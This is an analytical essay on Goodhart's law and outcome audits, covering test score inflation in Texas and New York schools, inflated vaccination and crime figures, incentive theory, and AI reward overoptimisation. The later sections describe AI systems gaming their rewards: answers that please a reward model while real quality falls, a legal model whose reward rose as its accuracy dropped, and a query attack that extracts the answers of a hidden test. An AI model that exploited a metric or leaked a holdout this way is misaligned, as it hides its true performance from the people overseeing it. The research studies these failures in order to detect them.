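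Between 1994 and 1998, Texas fourth-graders' reading scores on NAEP rose by 0.13 standard deviations for white pupils and 0.15 for pupils of colour. On TAAS, the gains were 0.31 for white pupils and 0.49 for the group that improved most. NAEP thus confirmed about two fifths of the TAAS gain for white pupils and perhaps three tenths for the group with the largest gain. The NAEP gains were also close to the national trend, so Texas's improvement in reading was not unusual.

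In fourth-grade mathematics, however, Texas gained between 0.25 and 0.43 standard deviations on NAEP, well above the national improvement, though its TAAS gains were larger still. The two sets of figures cover overlapping but not identical years, so it would be misleading to give a precise share of the TAAS gain that NAEP confirms. The NAEP results still support part of the state's claim here, so it would be wrong to dismiss the whole miracle.

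Results on the two tests differed most on racial inequality. On NAEP, the average white fourth-grader scored one standard deviation above the average black fourth-grader in reading in 1998, a slightly larger gap than in 1994. On TAAS, the gap had shrunk to about half that size, which officials cited as a success. TAAS may have been too easy for some pupils, which would artificially narrow the gap because the best pupils couldn't score any higher. But Klein and colleagues point out that this would also have limited the gains on TAAS, so it can't explain why they were so large.

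Klein and colleagues also gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools, a few weeks after the pupils took TAAS. Schools that did well on one of these tests generally did well on the others, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.88 between school averages. The correlations between those averages and the TAAS averages were only −0.07 to 0.21. Among individual pupils, TAAS still correlated moderately with the other tests. One would expect this difference between the school and pupil results if some schools prepared much harder for TAAS than others. But the schools were not a representative sample, and a correlation near zero is very imprecise with only 20 schools.

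Another explanation is that TAAS and NAEP measured different things. Jacob (2007), in *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement*, examined this with data on individual questions from both tests. Differences in skills and question format explained why fourth-graders improved faster on TAAS than on NAEP, but not why eighth-graders did. The fourth-grade result partly excuses the schools, because pupils may have learned the skills that TAAS tested. But the TAAS scores would still have misled a parent who took them as evidence about mathematics in general.

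### An average over 26 states

*Discrepancies Between Score Trends from NAEP and State Tests* (Ho, 2007) compared the two sets of trends in as many states as possible, because critics could say that researchers had picked places with suspiciously large gains. It covered 2003 to 2005, after the No Child Left Behind Act had made test-based accountability national policy.

Most states publish only the percentage of pupils above certain pass marks, and changes in these percentages are a poor basis for comparison. Suppose scores follow a normal distribution and every pupil improves by 0.1 standard deviations. If the pass mark is at the old average, the pass rate rises from 50% to 54%. If it is two standard deviations higher, the rate rises only from 2.3% to 2.9%. The same improvement would then look different on two tests with different pass marks. When the distribution changes shape, even whether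 the pass rate rises or falls can depend on the pass mark. In Arizona's NAEP reading results, for example, the change in the pass rate ranged from a rise of one percentage point to a fall of two.

Ho avoids this by estimating P, the probability that a randomly chosen pupil from the later year outscores a randomly chosen pupil from the earlier year. P is 50% when there is no overall change, and stretching or squeezing the score scale doesn't affect it. He then converts it into something like a change in standard deviations:

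V = √2 × Φ⁻¹(P)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, so V is zero when P is 50%. A state's pass rates at three or more marks are enough to estimate P fairly well. Many states had changed their tests or published too little data, so Ho could use only 82 of 200 possible state trends.

Across 26 states, gains on state tests over the two years exceeded NAEP gains by an average of 0.08 standard deviations, according to the summary in *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026). The paper puts the figure for later years at about 0.05. Jacob had found the same 0.08 average for four states in the 1990s.

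An excess of 0.08 is small for one pupil, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to the 53rd. But it is an average over many states and arose in only two years. White fourth-graders in Texas had an excess of 0.18 in reading over four years, about the same rate. When Thiessen, Magda and Ho extended the comparison to 2007, state gains were again significantly larger than NAEP gains.

Ho doesn't conclude that NAEP is right and the states are wrong. States choose what to teach, and a state that taught its own curriculum better might gain little on a test built around a national one. This is a reasonable caution about any single state, but it is a less convincing explanation of the average. Differences in content alone wouldn't obviously favour the state tests, whereas a tendency for teachers to concentrate on the test that counts would favour them.

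### How one score rises without the other

A test can cover only a small sample of a subject. This does little harm when nobody is preparing for that particular sample, because pupils who are good at the tested parts are usually good at the rest. High stakes give teachers a reason to raise pupils' performance on the tested parts alone, and teachers can use past papers to identify those parts.

Koretz and Béguin (2010), in *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems*, describe this with two sets of weights. Let πᵢ be how well pupils perform on one small element of the subject. Its test weight λᵢ is how much the score changes when performance on that element changes, and its inference weight wᵢ is how much the element matters to what people want to know. For small changes, then:

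change in score = Σ λᵢ Δπᵢ

change in outcome = Σ wᵢ Δπᵢ

Nobody can write down all the inference weights, but comparing them with the test weights shows that most elements of a broad subject are at least slightly important yet have a test weight of zero.

Suppose a mathematics course has ten equally important topics and the test reliably covers the same four. Teachers shift time from the other six to these four. Performance rises by 10 points on each tested topic and falls by 5 on each of the others. The test score rises by 10 points, while the average over the whole course rises by one. An audit test covering all ten topics would show a confirmed share of one tenth, even though pupils did learn the four tested topics better.

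Koretz and Béguin call this reallocation, and distinguish it from coaching, which exploits details that don't matter to the subject. Questions on Pythagoras's theorem, for instance, generally have whole-number answers, so one guide to a Massachusetts test told pupils to remember the ratios 3:4:5 and 5:12:13. Coaching distorts even the score for the topic tested, because a pupil who memorises these ratios can get the mark without knowing the theorem, and will be stuck on a triangle whose short sides are 2 and 3.

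Neither practice requires cheating or even seeing the test in advance. Texas released its questions after every test and wrote new ones each year, but the new questions closely resembled the old ones in content and format.

### Neal's case for two tests

Test writers could make questions less predictable, but the test would then be less useful for measurement. In *The Consequences of Using One Assessment System To Pursue Two Objectives*, Neal (2013) argues that the features that make a test good for measurement also make it bad for incentives.

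Suppose a city wants to know whether this year's fifth-graders are better at mathematics than last year's. If every question is new, a higher average could mean that the pupils are better or that the test is easier. Test agencies therefore need to know in advance how difficult at least some of the questions are. They repeat questions from the previous year, often a fifth of the test or more, or try new questions on other pupils first. They aim to make the repeated questions a miniature version of the whole test, and they write the rest to detailed specifications so that the tests stay comparable.

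All of this helps teachers who want to coach, because repeated questions are worth memorising and the specifications produce familiar formats that pupils can practise. If an agency stopped repeating questions and varied the formats, coaching would be less effective, but the agency could no longer tell whether achievement had risen. Neal concludes that no single test can do both jobs well with current methods.

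He proposes two systems. One would track achievement over time with a conventional, low-stakes test. The other would reward teachers using a test with new questions in unpredictable formats. Its scores wouldn't have to be comparable from year to year, because officials would group pupils who started at a similar level and rank them at the end. Teachers would do well if their pupils outperformed similar pupils elsewhere. University lecturers do something similar when they write a new examination each year and grade on a curve.

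Neal's main new evidence comes from the American examination for accountants. The pass rate on its regulation paper rose from just over 40% in 2005 to more than 50% in 2010, while the content and format stayed roughly the same. In 2011 the examiners changed the computer format but made no significant change to the content, and the pass rate fell by more than a tenth. He thinks preparation companies had learned to train candidates for the old format and had to start again.

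This is plausible, but the other three papers don't fit it well. Their format and content both changed in 2011, yet their pass rates fell by less, one of them by under 1%. If an unfamiliar format lowered pass rates so much, it should have done so on these papers too. Candidates had more than a year's notice of the content changes, which may have helped, but the example is still weaker than it first appears.

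Neal's argument for a separate low-stakes test doesn't depend on his proposal for a contest to give teachers incentives. NAEP is already such a test for states and some large urban districts, though not for individual schools. The contest is more speculative. Teachers would still have reason to neglect whatever an exam can't easily cover, and a ranking can't show whether pupils improved overall, because it only compares them with each other. Officials would need the low-stakes test to find out whether the contest was working.

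### Phelps's objections

Richard Phelps, who has worked in test development, accepts that score inflation is real and common, but thinks researchers have misunderstood its cause. In *The Source of Lake Wobegon*, Phelps (2010) goes back to Cannell's data and finds that all but one of the tests were low-stakes by today's usual definition, and nobody lost a diploma or a job over them. Schools bought the tests from publishers, looked at the questions in advance, reused the same papers for years and sometimes did their own marking. He thinks this lax security caused the inflation, and that administrators' main motive was to look good.

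He adds in a later book review, *Dan Koretz's Big Con*, that NAEP differs from an ordinary test without stakes because outsiders administer it under tight security. This is a good objection, because state tests and NAEP usually differ in both stakes and security, and a discrepancy between their results can't by itself show which is responsible. The objection applies to Klein and colleagues' Texas study, since teachers there gave TAAS to their own pupils.

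The results from the parallel form in the 1991 district study partly answer this. If teachers had drilled pupils on leaked questions, or had helped them during the district's test, scores should have dropped on the parallel form, which had different questions. They didn't, although pupils did much worse on other tests of the same subject. Only about 135 pupils took the parallel form, and practice from the first sitting may have hidden some of the drop. The result therefore doesn't rule out cheating, but it suggests that leaked questions were not the main reason for that district's high scores.

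Phelps also objects to calling the district's test high-stakes, because publicity is not the same as losing a job. He has a point about the term, but for an outcome audit, a superintendent who inflates scores to get good press is still putting pressure on the metric. Cannell's findings then suggest that fairly weak pressure is enough to inflate scores when security is poor. An audit is useful whichever explanation is right, because the scores have stopped measuring what pupils know. The dispute matters mainly for the remedy. If Phelps is right, outside administrators and new test papers would solve most of the problem without reducing the stakes.

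Phelps says that tests run this way don't show inflation, and gives Chile's university admission test as an example. This would be stronger evidence with an independent measure, because inflation is hard to see in the test's own scores. Tight security also does little to prevent reallocation. A secure test that covers the same four of ten topics every year still gives teachers a reason to neglect the other six. Phelps replies that good tests cover every item in the official standards and that competent test writers vary their questions. But covering a standard with one question is a fairly weak requirement, since most standards can be tested in many forms.

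Scores on a test without consequences may also be unreliable because pupils don't try, and Phelps criticises Koretz for trusting such scores. Low effort certainly makes the level of an audit score hard to interpret, but Klein and colleagues argue that it should be fairly constant from year to year, in which case it would not affect comparisons of changes in scores. Low effort could explain the Texas results only if pupils had tried less and less on NAEP while their real skills rose. That could happen, and Koretz and Béguin accept that changes in motivation could still cause bias. They see this and the patchy timetable of tests like NAEP as reasons to put audit questions inside the high-stakes test itself.

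Finally, Phelps reports that his review of more than 800 studies found largely positive effects of testing on achievement. This is compatible with score inflation, because testing might raise real achievement by 2 points and scores by 6, and a government would want to know both numbers.

### Vaccinations and recorded crime

The same kind of comparison has exposed problems outside education. From 2000, Gavi, an international alliance that funds vaccines, paid poor countries $20 for each additional child who received three doses of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. It calculated the payments from the governments' own figures. Household surveys offered a separate measure, since interviewers ask parents or check the child's vaccination card, and clinics earn nothing from the results.

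Stephen Lim and colleagues compared government reports with survey-based estimates in the *Lancet* in 2008. Governments in the scheme had reported 13.9 million additional children vaccinated by 2006, while the survey-based estimate was 7.4 million, just over half. Gavi had paid $290 million, but should have paid about $150 million based on the survey figures. Gavi sent auditors to recount clinic records, but a recount can't detect doses that clinics recorded and never gave.

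Justin Sandefur and Amanda Glassman later found a similar pattern in African statistics, and showed that the central government isn't always the one exaggerating. When governments replaced school fees with a grant for each pupil, official enrolment figures diverged from household survey estimates. The grants gave schools a reason to overstate their enrolment to the ministry, which may have believed them.

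Police in England and Wales, by contrast, wanted their metric to fall. They record the crimes that people report to them, and for years many forces had targets for reducing the total. Since the early 1980s, a national survey has also asked people whether they have been victims of crime, whether or not they told the police. The survey leaves out murder and crimes against businesses, so statisticians compare only the offences that both sources cover.

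Both the survey and the police figures showed crime falling in the years after 2006, but for comparable offences the police figures fell roughly twice as fast. The survey couldn't show whether the public was reporting fewer crimes or the police were recording fewer of those reported. Inspectors therefore compared victims' calls with police records, and in 2014 estimated that forces had failed to record 19% of the crimes reported to them. The statistics regulator had already withdrawn its quality mark from the police figures.

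## Two alternatives: checks inside the metric, and weaker incentives

Daniel Koretz ran some of the best-known comparisons between high-stakes tests and separate ones, but he came to think that a separate test was often a poor check. He proposed building the check into the high-stakes test instead. People who hold this third view agree that metrics need continued checking, but they want the check to be part of the metric. People who hold the fourth view would rely on the metric less, so that nobody has much reason to distort it.

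### Audit questions inside the test

Koretz and Béguin see other problems with separate audit tests besides low effort and a patchy timetable. NAEP covers only three grades and uses a different scale from the state tests, and the two tests may come to exclude different pupils. NAEP isn't entirely free of pressure either. *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education* (2026), a handbook chapter, calls it "low-stakes, but not no-stakes". Koretz and Béguin think a purpose-built audit test would solve only some of these problems.

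Their alternative, the self-monitoring assessment, mixes audit questions into the high-stakes test. The same pupils answer both kinds of question on the same day, with the same reason to try hard. Some audit questions cover parts of the subject that the test usually leaves out, and others cover familiar material in an unfamiliar style. For instance, an audit question on Pythagoras's theorem could allow a calculator and have an answer that isn't a whole number, to catch pupils who had only memorised the 3:4:5 ratio.

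Suppose a test repeats the same ordinary and audit questions each year. In the first year, pupils get 60% of the ordinary questions and 50% of the audit questions right. The ten-point difference may only mean that the audit questions are harder. By the third year, the figures are 72% and 53%, so the difference has grown to 19 points, and the gain on the audit questions is a quarter of the gain on the ordinary ones.

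This calculation needs audit questions in the first year, before the designers know which shortcuts teachers will find. Teachers can also study the audit questions once they have seen them. Koretz and Béguin suggest preparing several sets at the start and using them in turn, which helps more with this problem than with the unknown shortcuts.

Designers who wait a few years can aim the audit questions at shortcuts teachers actually use, but they lose the baseline wave. They also inherit a distorted scale. Test agencies assume the questions they repeat from year to year stay equally difficult. If teachers coach pupils on those questions, the agency mistakes the resulting gains for better mathematics and builds the inflation into the scale. An agency could correct for this by giving both sets of questions to pupils in another state, but that state would have little reason to agree.

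A cheaper solution is to compare groups. If coaching causes the difference between ordinary and audit questions, the difference should be larger where schools have more reason to coach. Koretz had already tried something similar in Kentucky with new and reused questions. In three of four mathematics comparisons, new questions were modestly harder relative to reused ones in schools with larger gains. He found no such pattern in reading.

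### Three pilots in New York

Koretz, Jennings and colleagues (2016), in *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments*, tried the idea on New York's mathematics tests in grades 4, 7 and 8. Score inflation there was already well known. In the testing programme's first three years, eighth-graders' average score on the state test rose nearly seven times as much as New York's NAEP average did over a four-year period that included those three years. The researchers therefore tested only whether audit questions could detect inflation and did not try to measure its size.

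In the first pilot, the researchers put six audit questions into trial papers that the state gave to small random samples of pupils. In the second, they added up to four to each version of the real test. The third was unplanned, and its audit questions were ones the state had added on previously untested parts of the curriculum when it lengthened its test.

With no baseline, the researchers had to compare groups of pupils. They were most interested in pupils who had scored up to three points below the mark for "proficient" the year before, because a school can raise its proficiency rate most easily by bringing these pupils up to that mark. If teachers had coached these pupils harder than others, the pupils should do relatively worse on the audit questions.

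The fourth-grade results fit this prediction. Seven of the eight versions of the test gave results reliable enough to analyse. In all seven, the difference between ordinary and audit questions was larger for pupils just below the mark, and in six the result was significant at the 0.001 level. Poverty was less strongly and less consistently associated with the difference. In the third pilot, its effect was about a third as large as that of being just below the mark.

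The audit worked less well in the older grades. In most seventh-grade versions, the two kinds of question differed little in difficulty, which suggests that the intended audit questions were too similar to the ordinary ones. In one of the older grades, the state seems to have made its whole test less predictable by the third pilot, which would have left little for the audit questions to detect.

Most of the known biases would hide inflation. A score based on four or six questions is very noisy, and the difference between two closely related scores is noisier still. The researchers also kept many audit questions close to the ordinary ones to keep other differences from distorting the comparison, but coaching could therefore have helped with both. In the first pilot, pupils may not have tried hard on a paper that didn't count.

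One possible bias runs in the opposite direction. The comparison assumes that, without coaching, the difference between scores on ordinary and audit questions would be about the same for all the groups compared. This may not hold in fourth grade, where the audit questions were harder than the ordinary ones. Very strong pupils can answer both kinds and very weak pupils can answer neither, so those in between may show the largest drop even if nobody coached them. The results are encouraging, but a first-year baseline would have made them much more convincing.

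### Keeping the scoring rule unpredictable

If predictable questions cause the trouble, a test agency could try to make the whole test unpredictable. Neal points out that scores would then be hard to compare from year to year. Koretz and Béguin think the agency would also have to write too many new questions. An employer has more freedom because it can change how much each task counts towards a bonus without writing new questions.

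*Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) models a worker who has two tasks and is the only one who knows which is easier. The worker concentrates on the easier task when the pay rule is published. An opaque rule leaves the worker unsure which task will pay more, so a cautious worker divides their effort between the two.

In a simplified example, a worker has ten hours and can produce 1.1 units an hour on task A or one unit an hour on task B. If the employer pays £10 a unit for both, the worker does only A and earns £110. Suppose the employer instead tosses a coin after the work is done, and pays £20 a unit for one task and nothing for the other. Doing only A still earns £110 on average, but half the time it earns nothing. If the worker's satisfaction grows with the square root of pay, the best plan is to spend about 5.2 hours on A and 4.8 on B,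 which earns about £115 or £95, depending on the toss.

This scheme makes the worker's pay riskier. If the worker could produce two units an hour on A, the best plan would pay either £267 or £67, compared with a certain £200 under the published rule. An employer would probably have to offer higher average pay to keep anyone in such a job. Ederer and colleagues find that opaque schemes generally impose more risk than transparent ones but still outperform them in some settings.

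The example also depends on the worker disliking risk. A worker who cared only about average pay would do only A under either rule. A training procedure that maximises a model's average score also ignores risk, so randomly changing the weights would do little to balance what the model learns.

### How a hidden test leaks

Developers of machine-learning models usually keep some test examples hidden, so that a model can't learn the answers in training. This is also a check inside the metric, and it becomes less reliable with repeated use. Suppose a hidden test has 100 yes-or-no questions and the examiner reveals only the total score. A developer submits a set of answers, changes the first one and submits again. The change in score shows which answer is right. By repeating this for each question, the developer can find all 100 answers in 101 submissions without the model learning anything about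 the subject.

Developers rarely do this on purpose, but repeatedly keeping whichever changes raise the hidden score has a weaker form of the same effect. In 2015 Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a "reusable holdout" (the holdout is the set of hidden examples) to slow the leak. The examiner compares a model's scores on the training and hidden examples. If the two are close, the examiner reports only the training score, which reveals very little about the hidden examples. If they are far apart, the examiner reports the hidden score with random noise added. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt's Ladder, from the same year, reports a new score only if it beats the developer's previous best by a set margin.

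Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, prove a limit on how far such a score can mislead. They consider a model that earns a reward whenever its error on a fixed hidden test falls, and loses the same amount whenever the error rises. All the intermediate steps cancel out:

total reward = error at the start − error at the end

The model therefore can't gain by forgetting something and relearning it, as it could if the rule ignored increases in error. In one experiment, a rule that did ignore them credited a model with 1.42 units of progress when its error had risen slightly.

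A real test has a limited number of cases, so a model's error on it differs somewhat from its error on the whole population of cases. Let Δ be the largest such difference for any model that training could produce. Mittal and Gupta prove that the measured improvement can exceed the true one by at most 2Δ, however long training lasts, because only the first and last models count. If there are N possible models, fixed in advance, and n randomly drawn cases, then with probability at least 1 − δ:

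Δ ≤ R √(ln(2N/δ) / 2n)

Here R is the largest possible error on one case. With R = 1, δ = 0.05 and 1,000 possible models, a test of 2,000 cases could overstate the improvement by up to about 10 percentage points. This limit falls to about 3 points with 20,000 cases. With 2,000 cases and a million possible models, it is about 13 points.

The proof is mostly simple addition. The difficulty is N, which must count every model that training could have produced. A large neural network could become so many different models that the limit is uselessly high. Mittal and Gupta acknowledge this and demonstrate it with an attack. Their attacker requested 8,000 scores on a test of 200 cases and overstated its improvement by 3.24 units, while the formula's limit for 8,000 models fixed in advance is 1.64. The theorem still holds, because the attacker chose each model after seeing earlier scores and could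 have reached far more than 8,000 models.

The overstatement from the attack fell to zero when the examiner rounded the scores, used the Ladder or released a single score at the end. Scoring each request on a fresh random sample of cases reduced it only to 1.37. Even without restrictions, the attack failed when the test had 3,200 cases or more. These experiments used artificial grid puzzles, so the exact numbers may not carry over to other models. Developers also learn less about which changes helped when the scores are restricted.

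### The reply to checks inside the metric

Supporters of separate audits can accept all this and still object that a built-in check misses much of what the metric misses. The hypothetical support company could mix test requests with known solutions into its assistant's queue. This would show whether the assistant gives correct answers, but not whether real customers understood them or gave up. Mittal and Gupta make a similar concession, since their limit doesn't establish whether the hidden test covers everything that matters to the model's users.

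A built-in check also requires someone to guess which shortcuts people will take. The household surveys exposed Gavi's inflated vaccination figures without anyone needing to know how clinics had produced them. But separate audits can't easily test the same pupils under the same pressure, the way the pilots did. The built-in check therefore seems best for detecting coaching on a known test, and the separate audit for finding out whether the test still represents the outcome.

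### Holmström and Milgrom's case for weaker incentives

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991) set out the main economic argument for the fourth view in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*. They consider a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. A bonus for the measured work makes the worker do more of it, partly by taking time from the rest. The employer should therefore offer a smaller bonus than it would if the measured work were the whole job, and in some cases no bonus at all.

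In the invented company, support staff could close tickets or tell engineers about recurring product faults, but the company counts only the tickets. Suppose an extra hour on tickets is worth £30 to the company and an hour spent reporting faults is worth £40. If the two tasks didn't compete for time, and luck didn't affect the ticket count, the best bonus for work on tickets would be £30 an hour. The table shows how the best bonus changes when work on tickets takes time away from reporting faults.

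| Fault reporting lost per extra hour on tickets | Value lost | Best bonus per hour |
|---|---|---|
| None | £0 | £30 |
| 30 minutes | £20 | £10 |
| 45 minutes | £30 | £0 |

If staff lost more than 45 minutes, the company would do better to discourage extra work on tickets. In a simple version of the model, the general formula is:

bonus = (B₁ − kB₂) / (1 + rσ²(1 − k²))

B₁ is the value of the measured work, B₂ is the value of the unmeasured work, and k is how much unmeasured work the worker gives up for each extra unit of measured work. r is the worker's dislike of risk, and σ² is the variance that luck adds to the measure. The table leaves luck out, so the denominator equals one. The bonus should be smaller when the measure is noisier, even if nobody games it.

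The argument assumes that people do some unmeasured work without a bonus, because they care about it or because it is part of the job. If the support staff reported faults only when paid to, cutting the ticket bonus would only reduce the number of closed tickets. Holmström and Milgrom also suggest separating the tasks, so that some employees do mostly measurable work for a bonus and others do the rest for a salary. Developers do something similar to cutting the bonus when they stop training a model before its score reaches its maximum.

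### Power's charge that audits become rituals

Michael Power, a British professor of accounting, doubts separate audits for a different reason. In *The Audit Society* (1997), he argues that auditing spread through British public life without much evidence that it worked. Auditors often can't judge whether a hospital treats patients well or a university teaches well, so they check whether the organisation has procedures and records for monitoring itself. The organisation then produces whatever the auditors can check, and the audit can reassure everyone even though it has barely examined the work.

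Power describes two ways auditing can go wrong. An organisation may set up an office to satisfy the auditors while everyone else carries on as before, so the audit changes nothing. Or the audit may change the work too much, with professionals spending their time documenting what they do and avoiding anything that is hard to document. He also observes that a failed audit usually leads to demands for more auditing. Someone who accepts his argument would expect an outcome audit to give managers another number to target, and might prefer to trust professional judgement.

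### The reply to weaker incentives

Smaller bonuses remove only some of the pressure. *Adapting to accountability* argues that score inflation depends on whether teachers feel strong pressure to raise scores, not on the specific rewards or penalties. Teachers in the 1991 district study, for instance, did not face the sanctions that later became common. A company that abolished its ticket bonus but still displayed everyone's closure rate on the office wall might see much the same behaviour.

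Holmström and Milgrom's formula also requires information that the metric can't provide. To choose between a bonus of £10 and none, the company has to know how much fault reporting it loses because of the bonus and what those reports are worth. Someone has to measure the neglected work at least occasionally, which is close to an outcome audit. Cutting the bonus without this information could sacrifice a real improvement.

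Power's criticism applies best to audits of records and procedures, such as Gavi's recount of clinic records. An outcome audit avoids the first kind of ritual if it measures the result directly, as the household surveys did. His point that organisations adapt to whatever auditors check applies more strongly to outcome audits, because managers who must regularly explain a poor audit result will soon want to improve it.

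### Evidence that would favour one design

An organisation would need a separate measure of the outcome to choose between these designs, even if the design it chose didn't use one. To test built-in checks, researchers could give the same pupils a high-stakes test with audit questions and a separate test of the same subject. If schools with large gaps between their scores on ordinary and audit questions also did unexpectedly badly on the separate test, the audit questions could replace the separate test for most purposes. If the two checks picked out different schools, researchers would have to find out which check was missing something.

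Developers could check whether a hidden test has leaked by drawing new cases from the same source and scoring their current model on both sets. If the model did much better on the old cases, the test would have leaked, and they would need to replace it or reveal less about the scores. Similar scores would support continued use of the test, but wouldn't show that it represents the outcome.

Testing the case for weaker incentives requires comparing bonuses of different sizes. A company with many support offices could randomly assign each one a large, small or zero ticket bonus, then interview customers and count useful fault reports at every office. If problems solved and fault reports stayed high under the small bonus, Holmström and Milgrom's remedy would be working. If solved problems fell along with closed tickets and fault reports didn't recover, the bonus had been producing real work,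 and the company should probably keep it and audit the results. If closures kept rising faster than solved problems at offices with no bonus, the pressure must be coming from something other than the bonus, and changing the pay would not be enough.

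## Does a validated metric stay valid once it is optimised?

Experiments on AI systems give the most direct evidence on the main disagreement between the first two views, which is whether a metric that tracked the outcome before anyone optimised it still tracks it afterwards. An AI developer can optimise the same model by many different amounts and score every version, while an employer can try only a few sizes of bonus in a few offices.

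### The 2022 gold-model experiment

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI wanted to know how far a developer can optimise a reward model's score before the answers get worse. Paying people to judge answers at every stage would have cost too much, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* they used the score of a large "gold" reward model as the outcome. They used the gold model to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained much smaller reward models on 90,000 of these labels and kept the rest for testing. A small model's score was the target metric.

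They raised this score in two ways. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers to a question with a language model and keeps the one that the small reward model scores highest. Reinforcement learning repeatedly adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

To measure the pressure, they calculated how far the optimised model had moved from the starting model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the probabilities that the two models give to the same answers:

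KL = average of log(probability under the optimised model / probability under the starting model)

The average is over answers from the optimised model, and KL is zero if optimisation has not changed the model. The distance d is the square root of KL. For best-of-n sampling, KL is log n − (n − 1)/n, where log is the natural logarithm.

The small model's score kept rising as d grew, while the gold score rose and then fell. Two formulas fitted the gold score R, measured from zero at the start:

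best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

In the best-of-n formula, α sets the early gain and β sets how quickly further optimisation erodes it. If α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2, where KL is 4 and n is about 147. The table also assumes that the target metric rises by one for each unit of d, because it rose roughly in a straight line in the experiment.

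| Answers to choose from | Target metric | Gold score | Confirmed share since the start | Confirmed share since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.67 | 56% | 56% |
| 147 | 2.00 | 0.80 | 40% | 16% |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.76 | 31% | −9% |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.53 | 17% | −32% |

By the last row the gold score has fallen by a third from its peak, but the confirmed share since the start is still positive. An auditor who compared each result only with the baseline wave would miss the decline, so it helps to compare successive waves too.

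With reinforcement learning, the peak comes where log d = α/β − 1. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger distance d than best-of-n sampling, both to improve the answers and to make them worse, so d can't be used to compare optimisation pressure between methods.

Some of the results support the first view. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the gold score up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models also had a smaller β, so a better metric tolerated more optimisation. But fitting the formula required gold scores for answers that had already been optimised, which a developer with only pre-launch data would not have.

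The regressional variant of Goodhart's law can't explain the fall, because independent, normally distributed noise would only shrink the gains. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the extremal variant, because optimisation produced answers unlike any the reward model had been trained on.

### What a gold model cannot show

One of their examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten answers to choose from, the small reward model picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With a hundred, it picked a description of a tornado, a mistake that the gold model detected with a score of −0.34. With 30,000, it picked a laborious definition of a pothole. The gold model scored this at 0.55, above the sponge, though most people would probably consider the sponge a better answer.

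A single riddle is weak evidence, but it shows how a gold score can differ from the real outcome. The experiment treats the gold model's scores as correct by definition, so it can't detect answers that both models wrongly score highly. Human judges can be fooled too. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as though it was grasping a ball. The real outcome could therefore start falling before the gold score does.

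### Later experiments

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. The paper used GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, came closer to an outcome audit. They trained a model on medical questions, each with a list of criteria for a good answer. A cheap AI judge checked each answer against its list, and the weighted share of criteria met was the reward. Every 20 training steps, the cheap judge and a stronger one both graded the model's answers to a separate set of questions. The stronger judge came from another developer and cost 20 times as much.

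Both scores rose until about step 240, when the stronger judge's score peaked at 31%. It then declined, while the weaker judge's score climbed to 72% by step 600. The gap widened from 29 to 44 points. In a second experiment, on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak.

If the stronger judge were equally harsh throughout, its harshness wouldn't affect these changes, but Yang and colleagues accept that its errors might change as the answers change. A survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), reports that errors can carry over between judges from different model families. Such shared errors would tend to hide a divergence, since both judges would reward the same bad answers.

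*Better Call Reward* (2026) avoids this problem by using questions with known answers. It trained a model for legal reasoning and tested it before and after on 320 questions that were not used in training. The model's accuracy fell by 43 percentage points. It got 141 questions wrong that it had previously got right, and only four right that it had previously got wrong. Meanwhile the reward rose, and the answers became longer and contained more citations and legal jargon. Anyone judging the answers by how professional they looked would have thought the model was improving.

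More data can help a metric withstand pressure, but only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on how much a developer can gain from a reward model trained on M comparisons:

largest gain is roughly proportional to √min(log M, K)

K is the permitted KL divergence and M is the number of comparisons. Once K exceeds log M, more optimisation brings no gain, and it can do harm if the reward model is imperfect. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only about 40%. In Aouad and colleagues' main experiment, which used a much larger gold model than the 2022 one, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score. Plain log M explained 99.0%, so the exact shape is uncertain, but growth in proportion to M fitted far worse. They did not test human preferences or train a language model against the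 reward, so the limit still needs checking under realistic conditions.

Another option is to keep renewing the metric. Gao and colleagues calculate that using k successive reward models during reinforcement learning, each trained on fresh feedback, would add βd log k to the gold score. This assumes that α and β stay the same and that distances add up across rounds. Going from one reward model to two would then help as much as going from two to four. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, likewise reports that retraining slows the deterioration, with diminishing gains.

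### When the size of the errors decides the result

These experiments can't show whether every metric eventually fails. Majka and El-Mhamdi distinguish four possible results of selecting cases above an ever higher threshold on the metric. The result depends partly on the "tails" of the goal and the error, meaning how common extreme values are. Extreme values are rarer in a normal distribution, which has a thin tail, than in a power law, which has a heavy one.

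| Result | What happens to the goal as optimisation increases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | It approaches its maximum, and the metric stays informative | Heavy-tailed goal, thin-tailed error |
| Benign | It approaches its maximum, though its correlation with the metric among top scorers falls to zero | Goal and error both normal, with the goal varying more |
| Weak | It never gets beyond some level below its maximum | Thin-tailed goal, independent heavy-tailed error |
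| Strong | It falls to its minimum | Thin-tailed goal, heavy-tailed error that is largest when the goal is low |

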